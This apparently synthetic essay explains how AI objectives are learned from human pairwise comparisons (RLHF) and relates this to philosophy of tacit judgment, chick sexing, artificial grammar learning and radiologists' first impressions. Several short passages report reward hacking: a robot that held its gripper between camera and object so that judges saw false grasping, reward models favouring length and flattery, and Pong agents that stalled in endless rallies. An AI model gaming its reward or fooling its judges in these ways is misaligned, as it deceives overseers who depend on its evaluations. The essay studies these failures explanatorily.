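# Recognizing quality without defining it: expert judgment and objectives learned from comparisons

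## What is an objective built on comparisons rather than criteria?

A comparison-based objective is a goal for an AI system that engineers learn from people's choices between pairs of items, instead of writing it as a formula or a list of criteria. Someone picks the better of two answers or two short videos. A statistical model learns from many of these pairwise comparisons to predict what people would choose, and engineers then train a second system to get high scores from that model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common step in turning a language model into a chatbot. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method relies on people's choices because nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from an answer.

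The method relies on people being able to judge quality better than they can explain it. An editor may see at once that one of two paragraphs is better, then give reasons that would fit the worse one just as well. The editor is applying a tacit standard, one that people use in judging but cannot fully state. A criterion, by contrast, is a stated feature or condition, such as "under 500 words", that anyone can check without sharing the editor's taste.

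### Polanyi and the connoisseur

The classic account of this gap comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was a cyclist, who may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a wrong idea, and can still ride. *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* (Polanyi, 1964) gives the rule that a cyclist corrects a lean by steering into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. The rule is correct, but knowing it is not enough to keep a beginner from falling.

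Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. For Polanyi, knowledge is tacit when people rely on particulars they cannot name to attend to the whole those particulars make up. People recognize faces this way. Any description of a friend fits millions of strangers, yet nobody confuses the friend with them. Polanyi mentions that the British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses assembled a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, and recognized Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

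Connoisseurship is the trained form of this ability. Polanyi discusses it in the chapter on skills in his main book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He accepts in the book that an art can have rules, but in a passage quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he calls them maxims, which help a person who already has practical knowledge of the art but cannot replace that knowledge. Many of his cases came from medicine. Gelwick, in *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine*, retells one from a 1960 address. A psychiatrist showed his students a patient having a rare kind of fit, and they argued over whether it was epileptic or hystero-epileptic. The psychiatrist told them that it was a true epileptic seizure, that he could not tell them how to recognize one, and that they would learn by continued experience.

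An obvious objection is that if the psychiatrist can teach the skill, he can put it into words after all. Polanyi answered that a teacher who points at examples leaves the pupil to discover, by his own effort, what the teacher could not say. Another objection is that claiming knowledge one cannot express sounds self-contradictory. Here Polanyi relied on an experiment that Lazarus and McCleary published in 1949. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. They did not have to claim knowledge they could not express, because the experimenter reported what they knew.

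*Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes Polanyi's best-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that careful analysis can make tacit knowledge less tacit. His wording describes what the person judging is able to say, and it leaves open whether anyone could work out the rule.

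Most of his cases also differ from judging how good an essay or painting is. The man in the film either was Gold or was not. The essay *Connoisseurship* separates establishing who made a work from appreciating how good it is, though both go by that name. There is a fact about who made a work, whether or not anyone can recover it. It is much less clear what would show a confident expert to be wrong about how good the work is, and most of what people want from a chatbot's prose is a matter of appreciation.

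### "I know it when I see it"

A famous statement of a tacit standard comes from Justice Potter Stewart's short separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). Ohio had convicted Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, of obscenity for showing Louis Malle's film *The Lovers*. Stewart concluded that the Constitution allows obscenity laws to punish only hard-core pornography. He declined to define that category further and thought he might never be able to do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and he concluded that the film was not hard-core pornography.

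The Court threw out the conviction, but Stewart's phrase did not become the legal test. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964)*, six justices found the film not obscene but wrote four opinions, none with the support of more than two. Justice Brennan, who announced the judgment, used a written criterion from an earlier case, *Roth v. United States*: whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the dominant theme of the whole work appeals to prurient interest. Justices Black and Douglas rejected censorship altogether. Three justices dissented, two of them because they thought Ohio had enough evidence to convict. The written criterion produced no more agreement among the justices than Stewart's phrase did.

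In 1973, *Miller v. California* replaced the *Roth* test with a new one. Stewart joined the dissent, which objected largely to the vagueness of the existing tests, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Potter Stewart and "I Know It When I See It"* points out. Vagueness is a fair worry in criminal law, where people need to know beforehand what is illegal. Training a machine, by contrast, requires many verdicts but not the reasons for them.

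### The simulated backflip

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Somebody normally has to write the rule that calculates the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The rule has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to calculate from those readings how well the egg is scrambled. A simple approximation often produces a robot that scores well but does something its owner did not want.

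Their best-known demonstration used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the goal was a backflip. A companion post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), prints the reward that its researchers wrote by hand for the same task. In the post's own variable names, it is:

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Backroll is the speed of backward rotation, height is how far the body is off the ground, and backslide is backward drift. The remaining term, vel_act, multiplies the motor commands by the speeds of the joints. The formula rewards the robot for spinning backwards, and rewards it more for doing so high up and with some force. It has no term for a clean landing, and it is hard to see how to write a term for grace.

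Writing a reward function by hand took two hours, and the robot did flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from human comparisons. For that version, a person watched pairs of short clips and picked whichever looked closer to a backflip, about 900 times in under an hour. Meanwhile, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice and learned to flip, land upright and do it again.

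This is thin evidence. The researchers themselves chose between the clips and judged the result more elegant. The written objective also partly worked, since it produced a backflip, but it didn't distinguish a good backflip from a poor one.

In a stricter test in the same paper, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had an official score. They hid the score from the program, trained it on comparisons alone, and then measured its performance. On simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary training on the real score. On Atari video games, results with 5,500 comparisons were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the real score, because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because one- or two-second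 clips of that game are confusing to watch.

### From judge to trained system

The path has four stages and starts with a judge. In the 2017 experiments, the judge saw two clips and could prefer one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. For a chatbot, the judge reads two answers to the same question.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons far more consistently. But a comparison doesn't show how good either answer is in absolute terms. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

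The third stage is the reward model, a neural network that gives every item a score. Training adjusts the network until the items people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two items' scores determines the predicted probability that a person will choose one over the other. The 2017 version also assumed that one judgment in ten was random, since people make some mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

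Finally, another system trains against that number as if it were an ordinary reward, which reduces the amount of human feedback needed. In 2017, the judges gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, and the reward model scored the rest. The stages also ran in a loop, so as the program improved, the judges saw new clips, mostly ones on which several copies of the reward model disagreed.

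Lambert says a core intuition behind the approach is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Someone judging a backflip, for example, doesn't need to be able to do one or steer a one-legged robot through one.

### What the method takes for granted

Three terms help describe how this can go wrong. Reliability is how consistently judgments repeat across judges or occasions. A kitchen scale is reliable if it reads 500 grams every time for the same bag of flour. Validity is how well judgments track the quality they are meant to track. A driving test is valid to the extent that the people who pass it drive safely. A surface correlate is an observable feature that tends to accompany quality but isn't what makes the work good. Red skin on an apple is an example, because shoppers who choose by colour do fairly well until growers start breeding for colour.

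For a comparison-based objective to deliver what people wanted, five things have to hold:

1. Judges recognize quality when they see it.
2. They agree enough, with each other and with themselves, for their choices to form a pattern.
3. What they agree on is quality.
4. The reward model learns that quality and not a surface correlate of it.
5. The score still tracks quality after another system has trained hard to raise it.

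None of these assumptions is safe, and several already caused trouble in the early work. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its gripper between the camera and the object. This only looked like grasping, but the judges approved it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

People's comparisons also didn't always agree. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as agents trained on the same number of error-free computer-generated ones, or slightly worse. Often they only matched agents trained on 40% fewer computer-generated comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the gap came from mistakes, inconsistency between the contractors and their uneven pace of work.

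People can also agree reliably on the wrong thing. Lambert lists flattery among the known biases in preference data, since judges tend to favour answers that agree with their own beliefs, even when those answers are less accurate. Lambert also lists length, a bias that a reward model can easily pick up.

The fifth assumption can fail even with a faultless judge. In one test, Christiano and colleagues had a computer make the comparisons from the true score of the game Pong, so none was mistaken, but they collected all of them at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal. Some of the programs trained against it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

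## Can someone judge correctly without a definition?

A comparison-based objective needs judges who can recognize quality without defining it. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether anybody can do that.

### Socrates and the priority of definition

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that this is the pious thing to do. Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro gives his own prosecution as an example. Socrates won't accept examples, because he wants the one idea that makes all pious acts pious, so that he will have "a standard to which I may look" and can measure any action against it.

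In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates is asked whether virtue can be taught. He replies that he can't know what virtue is like until he knows what it is, just as someone who has no idea who Meno is can't know whether Meno is rich. Scholars call this principle the priority of definition. Applied to essays, it means that someone who can't say what a good essay is can't know that an essay is good.

The philosopher Peter Geach called this way of thinking a fallacy in 1966. Wolfsdorf (2004) quotes the two assumptions Geach objected to: that a person who knows he is applying a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it, and that examples are no use in finding its meaning. Geach replied that we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use to express them, and that a set of examples can be more useful than a formal definition.

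Socrates' own method gives Geach some support. In the *Republic*, someone suggests that justice is paying back what you owe, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and wants them back. Everyone agrees that returning them would be wrong. They could hardly use this case to reject the definition unless they could already judge it without one.

Plato can be defended, though, because the *Meno* also distinguishes knowledge from true opinion. Socrates admits that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as well as a man who knows the way. True opinion is just less stable, because the person who has it can't explain why it is true. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy" (1998)* argues along these lines that what Geach found is a harmless consequence of what Plato meant by knowledge, not a fallacy.

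If that is right, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A judge with no definition may still have true opinions, and learning an objective from comparisons requires only that those opinions be true and steady. But a definition would help to catch a confident judge who is wrong, which is a risk with someone as confident as Euthyphro.

### Family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein used the word "game" to explain how people can use a word in the same way without consulting a definition. Chess has a winner, but a child bouncing a ball off a wall doesn't win anything. Patience has no opponent, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes no skill. Each game resembles some of the others, but Wittgenstein found no feature that they all share. He compared them to a family in which some members have the same nose and others the same walk, and he called this pattern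 family resemblance. We explain what a game is by describing a few and adding that these and similar things are games, which he didn't consider a poor substitute for a definition.

Wittgenstein's account explains how people learn words like "game" better than it explains why they go on to agree about them. Any two things are alike in some respect. Wars have sides, rules and winners, so a learner who had only the examples might count them as games. Examples work because learners already find the same similarities important, a fact Wittgenstein describes more than he explains.

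Wittgenstein may have been wrong that games have no feature in common. Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they choose to hit it with clubs. Philosophers still dispute this, but even if Suits was right, people had used the word "game" correctly for centuries without his definition.

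### Sibley's vase

Frank Sibley thought that words like "graceful" were looser still. In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), he distinguished remarks that anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can make, such as that a painting uses pale colours, from remarks that require taste, such as that it is delicate or balanced. By taste he meant an ability to notice things, not personal liking. He accepted that a vase is delicate because of its non-aesthetic features, but claimed that no description of those features can oblige anyone to agree that it is delicate.

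Suppose a friend tells you over the telephone that a vase is pale pink, slim, light, somewhat curving and lightly mottled, with no sharp contrasts. These features are typical of delicate things, but just as typical of insipid or washed-out ones. Even if your friend lists more features typical of delicacy, the vase may still turn out to be insipid, so you have to look at it to judge whether it is delicate.

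According to Sibley, "graceful" works differently from "intelligent". No fixed list defines "intelligent", but being good at chess can only count in favour, and if we hear enough such things about someone, we can't deny that the person is intelligent. "Graceful" also differs from "valid contract". Offer and acceptance make a valid contract unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it, so once we know that nothing of the kind happened, we know the contract is valid. But hearing that a vase has no harsh angles or loud colours doesn't tell us whether it is graceful.

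Sibley accepted that rules can exclude an aesthetic quality. For example, if a painting consists of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground, we can know without seeing it that it can't be garish.

Sibley also imagined a man with no taste who hides this by working out rules from observation. The man is often right, but a slight change in an object could make his calculations wrong at any time. If we told him that a clumsy vase was delicate and invented reasons, he wouldn't catch us. Sibley concluded that such a man only guesses that a thing is delicate, while other people see that it is.

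Sibley denied that the rules are simply too complicated to write out. Even with a name or a sample for every shade and curve, he argued, we couldn't state the conditions, because the same colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. This is the weakest step in his argument. In chess, the same pawn move can win in one position and lose in another, and exact rules still determine which. Sibley's point rules out any checklist in which each feature always counts the same way, but not necessarily a rule that accounts for how the features combine.

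### What the critics left standing

Ted Cohen (1973) attacked Sibley's initial division between terms that need taste to apply and terms that don't. He doubted that anyone could sort terms this way, because words like "graceful" have many everyday uses that call for no special sensitivity. Kivy (1973), in *Are Aesthetic Terms Ungovernable?*, objected that "taste" doesn't ordinarily mean a special ability to notice qualities. This objection matters because Sibley had said that the absence of conditions was part of what "taste" means. Kivy also argued that conditions do govern at least some of these terms. A more recent paper, *The Myth of the Aesthetic*, adds that elegance and delicacy were on Sibley's list because critics of his time prized them, and that a list made today would include starkness and transgression.

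These objections weaken Sibley's category more than his argument. In *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*, Kulka concedes that it is circular to define aesthetic terms by taste and taste by the ability to use those terms. But he replies that Sibley never promised a definition and could rely on readers to know roughly which words he meant. It would be odd to fault Sibley for not giving a definition when his subject is judgment without definitions.

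Counterexamples are a stronger objection to Sibley's claim that no set of conditions is enough to justify applying an aesthetic term. Kulka points out that someone who hears of a tall building with pointed arches, ribbed vaults and flying buttresses can conclude that it is Gothic. Similarly, a play that repeats its first three minutes for two hours is boring. Many descriptive terms and some terms of blame therefore do have such conditions. Kulka keeps Sibley's claim only for terms of praise, such as "beautiful" or "well balanced".

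The philosopher Eddy Zemach, whose objections Kulka discusses, thought even this claim was too strong. A good musician can tell what a piece is like from its score, which describes it in non-aesthetic terms. Zemach compared Sibley's man without taste to a colour-blind physicist, who never sees red but can pick out red objects by measuring wavelengths. A reward model is much like the physicist if Zemach is right, and like Sibley's guesser if he is wrong.

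Kulka accepts that a complete description of a work determines its aesthetic qualities, but says that a complete description of one painting is not a rule about paintings. An almost complete description can also mislead badly. If the Mona Lisa had a twisted mouth and crossed eyes, more than 99% of a point-by-point description would stay the same. He also argues that if rules for beauty existed, someone could publish a manual for producing masterpieces, and it would be a bestseller.

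Neither argument fully proves his point. The altered Mona Lisa shows that counting matching points is a bad way to measure likeness between paintings, but a better rule could give the mouth more weight. The lack of a manual shows only that nobody has found a rule short enough for a painter to follow.

People who compare two answers are asked which is better, and that takes a further step beyond judging whether an answer is graceful. Sibley left overall verdicts out of his 1959 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), he argued elsewhere that grace and balance are general reasons for calling a work good, even though a graceful passage can make a particular work worse. Kulka, openly playing devil's advocate, argues that we have no rational basis for calling one work more balanced than another, even when the two are very similar, because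 each achieves its balance with its own materials. If he is right, people can't justify their comparisons, but they might still make them consistently.

### Hume's true judges

If rules don't make a judgment of taste correct, perhaps the judge does. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

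Hume adds that the kinsmen would have been just as right if nobody had emptied the barrel, but they would have found it harder to prove. He thought that general rules of art, drawn from works that people already admire, can prove a critic right, as the key proved the kinsmen right.

The comparison is imperfect because the key proves that there was leather and iron in the wine, but not that the wine was good. Two tasters could detect every trace of leather and still disagree about whether it spoils the wine.

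Hume held that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who he thought were very rare. They have good sense and notice small differences. They have practised judging the kind of work in question, compared many examples of it, and put prejudice aside.

The usual objection is that this is circular, because good works are defined as those true judges approve, and true judges as those who approve good works. Hume anticipated the objection and called the question of how to find these critics "embarrassing". He replied that whether someone has the five marks is a question of fact. This is plausible for some of the marks. We can find out how many poems a critic has read, or whether the critic is the poet's friend or rival, without knowing which poems are good. We can also test a wine taster's delicacy by dropping a key in the barrel and seeing whether the taster detects it.

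The reply works less well for the other marks. Comparison trains a critic only if the critic has met "superior beauties", and somebody has to decide which those are. Hume also says the best way to establish delicacy of taste is to appeal to models on which nations and ages have agreed. The authority of those models must then come from something other than the critics' judgment, or the argument is circular again.

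Hume offers survival as a test of quality. Homer pleased Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased Paris and London. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds several standards hinted at in Hume's essay, among them the ideal spectator and the test of time. Combining these two breaks the circle, because we can check critics against works that have lasted, then trust the ones who do well to judge new works.

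That procedure isn't circular, but it depends on the quality of the record, and schools and churches can keep people reading a book for reasons other than its merit. Hume thought that ranking John Ogilby with Milton, or Bunyan with Addison, was like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Readers still rank Milton above Ogilby, but Bunyan's reputation caught up with Addison's long ago, and many readers would now rank him higher. A new kind of work has no long record to use.

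Hume also accepted that two good judges can sometimes disagree without either being mistaken. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right.

### Three claims about unstated standards

**The judge cannot state the standard.** Geach and Wittgenstein support this claim, as do Polanyi's cases. Somebody else may still be able to state the rule. Most English speakers, for example, say "big red ball" and never "red big ball" but cannot explain why, while grammarians have written down rules for adjective order.

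**Nobody has stated it.** Kulka's missing manual supports this claim. So does a 1949 paper by the philosopher Arnold Isenberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Isenberg said that all the world's criticism contains no purely descriptive statement about which anyone would say beforehand that they will like the work more if it is true. Both describe only what has been stated so far, and someone could still state a definition, as Suits did for games if he was right.

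**It cannot be stated.** This claim needs a much stronger argument, and of the arguments above, only Sibley's really addresses it. The part of his argument that survives supports a narrower claim, that no checklist of features is enough to establish that a term of praise applies. Kant denied that there are any principles of beauty. Hume thought that there are, and that observation can discover them, even though people don't judge by reasoning from them. As the encyclopedia points out, whether people judge by principles and whether principles exist are separate questions.

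Sibley's argument therefore does not rule out a rule with millions of interacting terms that closely matches the verdicts of good judges, though no critic could recite it. Such a rule would not have satisfied Socrates, because he could have used it to judge whether any action was pious without learning what makes pious things pious.

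## How do people learn to see what they cannot describe?

An expert may follow a rule without being able to state it, and an outsider can sometimes work it out. The best-known case is chick sexing, the job of sorting newly hatched chicks into males and females. Macmillan's *Hmm…Male or Female?*, a caption in a psychology textbook, gives the popular account, that experienced sexers "just know" at a glance but cannot easily say how they know.

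### Sorting chicks

Egg producers want only female chicks, because males eat feed without laying eggs and keep the females away from food and water. But a rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching, so for most of history farmers had to wait to find out which chicks were female. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers found a difference between the sexes that is visible on the first day.

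*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how a chick sexer works. The sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings, and uses both thumbs and a forefinger to turn its vent (the opening under the tail) outward. This exposes a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. The sexer looks at it for about half a second under a 200-watt bulb, then puts the chick in the male or female tray.

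Trainee chick sexers learn on live birds, and experts check their answers. Five professionals told Biederman and Shiffrar that they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4% at 960 chicks an hour. These are their own estimates, but they had good reason to know, because hatcheries paid them by the number of birds they sexed correctly. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correct answer and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone below about 97% lost money. The UK government's *Chick Sexer* (2005), a guide for officials handling work permits, sets the minimum at 700 chicks an hour with 98% accuracy, after three years of training.

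When chick sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs, but readers who disagree about the quality of an essay have no similar test to settle it.

Much of the training consisted of learning "types", the many shapes that the bead and the folds around it can take. One sexer thought there were 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand. None of the five remembered anyone showing them a simple diagram.

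### One minute of instruction

Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to see the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male bead bulges outward, while the female bead is flat or curves inward. They drew the shapes for Carlson, and he agreed that the sexes could be told apart this way.

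To test the rule, they asked 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing to sort the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. Nobody told them how they had done. The participants at one university then spent about a minute reading a sheet explaining where to find the bead and how to tell that it looks round in males, "like a ball or watermelon", and flat or pointed in females, like an upside-down pine tree. The 16 participants at the other university got no instructions. Everyone then sorted the pictures again in a different order, and the five professionals sorted them too.

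The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, so they were much harder to sex than a normal tray of chicks. Because the articles' author had also counted how often each type occurred among 10,000 chicks, Biederman and Shiffrar could estimate how each group would have scored on an ordinary mix.

| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Estimate for an ordinary mix |
|---|---|---|
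| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice alone doesn't explain the gain, since the novices without instructions slipped from 59.0% to 54.1%.

The novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated how often each group got each picture right, then compared the groups' results across the pictures. The correlation between novices and professionals rose from .21 before instruction to .82 after, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In one picture, the camera angle made a female's bead look convex, and all five professionals called her a male, which suggests that they were relying on the bead's shape.

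The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. A sexer with a live bird can vary the pressure on the bead and watch its shape change, which is impossible with a picture. None of the professionals had seen pictures of the organs before, and four of the five had retired. On an ordinary mix, the instructed novices would have misjudged about one chick in ten, while a working professional misjudges fewer than one in fifty. Even if the novices had mastered the handling, they would have lost about $2.67 on every hundred chicks at the 1960s hatchery's rates.

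The experiment has two weaknesses. Biederman and Shiffrar found their rule by studying the same 18 pictures they used to test it, so it might work less well on new ones. They also chose who got the instructions by university instead of at random. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain why accuracy rose by more than 20 points after a minute's reading.

So a large part of this supposedly inexpressible skill fits on one sheet of paper. Several sexers had already put some of it into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". According to Oregon State University's *Sexing chicks*, a Japanese pioneer named Kojima examined 20,000 chicks and wrote a guide to the forms and colours of the bumps. More recently, a sexer quoted in The Independent's *British chicken sexing in crisis* said that males look more three-dimensional and females look flat, though the two look very similar in about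 10% of chicks.

The rule doesn't cover those harder chicks well. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers learn the rare types one by one and recognize them by other contours, which may not indicate sex in common types. That would explain why the skill takes years to perfect even though its basic rule is simple. They suggest that an album of rare types could shorten the training, because a trainee might otherwise wait months to see a rare type.

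### What lies behind a glance

Some chick sexers say they can tell a chick's sex without seeing any sign of it. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey argues that even judgments like this rely on cues, observable features that a judge may use, knowingly or not. People feel that they recognize the whole at once only because they can't observe themselves using the parts.

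Britain faced this problem in 1940, when it feared invasion and needed many people who could identify aircraft quickly. Some enthusiasts were already very good at it, but they did not know how they had learned or how to teach anyone else. The training centres had to find methods by trial and error. Modern courses tell soldiers which features to look at, and this works better than just showing them a lot of aircraft.

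Bird-watchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look that lets them identify a bird that is too far away, or seen too briefly, for them to make out its features. Shen, Mack and Palmeri (2014), in *Studying real-world perceptual expertise*, tested 23 bird experts online and found that the experts identified a bird's species as fast as they identified it as a bird. With dogs, which they knew less well, they were slower to identify the breed than to identify the animal as a dog.

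Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird with a jizz nobody recognized. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The story fits his account, since losing one part was enough to change how the whole bird looked.

His main evidence comes from reading. In experiments, people who had to say whether a word named a flower often said yes to "rows", because it sounds like "rose". They must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing, since fluent readers feel that they take in whole words at a glance.

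Reading is a convenient example for Horsey because words are made of separate parts that an experimenter can swap one at a time. The parts of a bird's posture are less obvious. His conclusion is still plausible if the cues work in combination, like the features of Sibley's vase.

Horsey also explains why farmers could handle chicks for thousands of years without learning to sex them. On his account, people learn unconsciously from repeated examples, but only about features they attend to. Inborn tendencies draw a child's attention to whatever distinguishes a dog from a cat, but nothing draws anyone's attention to a pinhead-sized bump inside a chick. Somebody has to point out the bump before a person can learn unconsciously from examining thousands of chicks.

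### Learning from strings of letters

In chick sexing, it is hard to know exactly what a trainee has learned. Psychologists can better control what people learn by using an artificial grammar, a set of rules for making strings of letters. The rules can be drawn as a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to an exit and writing down each letter along the way produces a grammatical string, such as VTVTM. Participants study some of these strings without knowing that there are rules. The experimenter then tells them that the strings follow rules, but not what the rules are, and asks which of a new set of strings also follow them.

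Arthur Reber introduced the method in 1967 as a laboratory version of language learning. *Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, looks back on that work fifty years later. Participants became sensitive to the structure of the grammar, seemingly without awareness of it. They had less help than trainee chick sexers, since they saw only correct examples and nobody pointed out their mistakes. In a later experiment cited in *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, people who said they were literally guessing classified 65% of strings correctly, though there were only ten of them and their scores varied a lot.

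Arthur Reber concluded that people unconsciously absorb the grammar itself. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey, in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, proposed instead that people make up their own informal rules and apply them consciously. They tested this by asking participants what they based their judgments on.

*Synthetic grammar learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) suggests an even simpler explanation, that people learn which pairs of letters are permitted. Some participants studied whole strings, while others saw only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. Both groups then judged new strings equally well, although the second group had never seen a grammatical string. In another experiment, the ungrammatical strings contained only permitted pairs, but in the wrong places, and people judged these only slightly better than chance. A third experiment tested which pairs people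 consciously recognized, and this knowledge appeared to be enough to explain their performance on an ordinary grammar test.

The second experiment matters most for learning a standard from examples. Its participants had mostly learned to recognize familiar pairs, a surface correlate of the grammar. Grammatical strings usually contain familiar pairs, so an ordinary test could not show that participants were relying on the pairs instead of the rules. Only strings that contain the right pairs but break the rules can reveal the difference.

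Letter pairs can't explain everything, however. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* (2012) used grammars in which letters far apart in a string depend on each other. When participants tried to pick the string that broke the pattern, they were still quite likely to pick the one that followed it, a mistake they could have avoided if they had consciously known which was which. Scott and Dienes, in *The Conscious, the Unconscious, and Familiarity*, suggest that such people go by a feeling of familiarity. Strings that resembled the studied ones felt more familiar, and this feeling predicted people's judgments even when they had no confidence in them. People are conscious of this feeling but may not know what causes it.

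Part of the dispute is about statistics. To show that learning is unconscious, a researcher has to show that people learned something and were unaware of it. A small or noisy test can easily fail to detect awareness. Discover's *Evidence for "Unconscious Learning" Questioned* reports a review by Vadillo and colleagues of a related effect, in which people find a target faster when the clutter around it repeats an earlier layout. In 78.5% of cases, there was no significant evidence of awareness. If nobody were ever aware, about 95% of tests should be non-significant, so the lower figure suggests that some people were aware.

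Researchers still disagree about unconscious processing. For *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) brought together researchers from rival camps, who agreed on ten recommendations for better experiments and listed nine issues they had not resolved. Phillips argued in a reply, *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, that the camps would still disagree even if everyone followed the recommendations, because their disagreement is about theory.

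For an objective learned from comparisons, what the judges know matters more than whether they know it consciously, because someone who judges by letter pairs will give the same verdicts whether or not they can name the pairs.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes feel that a mammogram (breast X-ray) looks abnormal before they can say what is wrong or where. Psychologists call this first impression the "gist" and test it by showing an image too briefly for anyone to search it.

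Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 200 mammograms to 23 specialists for half a second each. Each image showed one breast, which the specialists rated from 0 (confident it was normal) to 100 (confident it was abnormal). There were 40 images of each of five kinds: breasts with cancer, breasts of healthy women, healthy breasts of women with cancer in the other breast, and two kinds of older images from women who later developed cancer. In one of those last two kinds, even a second look with hindsight revealed no sign of cancer.

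The researchers measured performance by the chance that a specialist would rate a random image of a given kind above a random normal one, so guessing gives .50. The median specialist scored about .81 for images with cancer and .64 for the healthy breast of a woman with cancer. For the older images with no visible sign of cancer, the median was only about .56, but 20 of the 23 specialists scored above .50. This effect is very small, but AuntMinnie's *Radiologists 'get the gist' of cancer in breast images* reports similar scores from another experiment, .53 and .54, for images taken three years before any visible cancer.

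In an earlier experiment that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones at a glance but did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. This resembles Polanyi's description of relying on particulars one can't name.

Researchers have begun to identify some of the cues radiologists respond to. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, review an experiment that removed either the fine detail or the coarse shading from mammograms. Radiologists' d-prime, a measure of how well they told two kinds of image apart (0 means guessing), was 1.06 on intact images, 0.96 with only the fine detail and 0.26 without it, so the cues are mostly in the fine detail. Breast density is a known risk factor but is hardly related to the radiologists' ratings, so it can't be the only cue. Siviengphanom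 and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, predicted that impression from computer-measured image features, as Horsey's account would lead one to expect.

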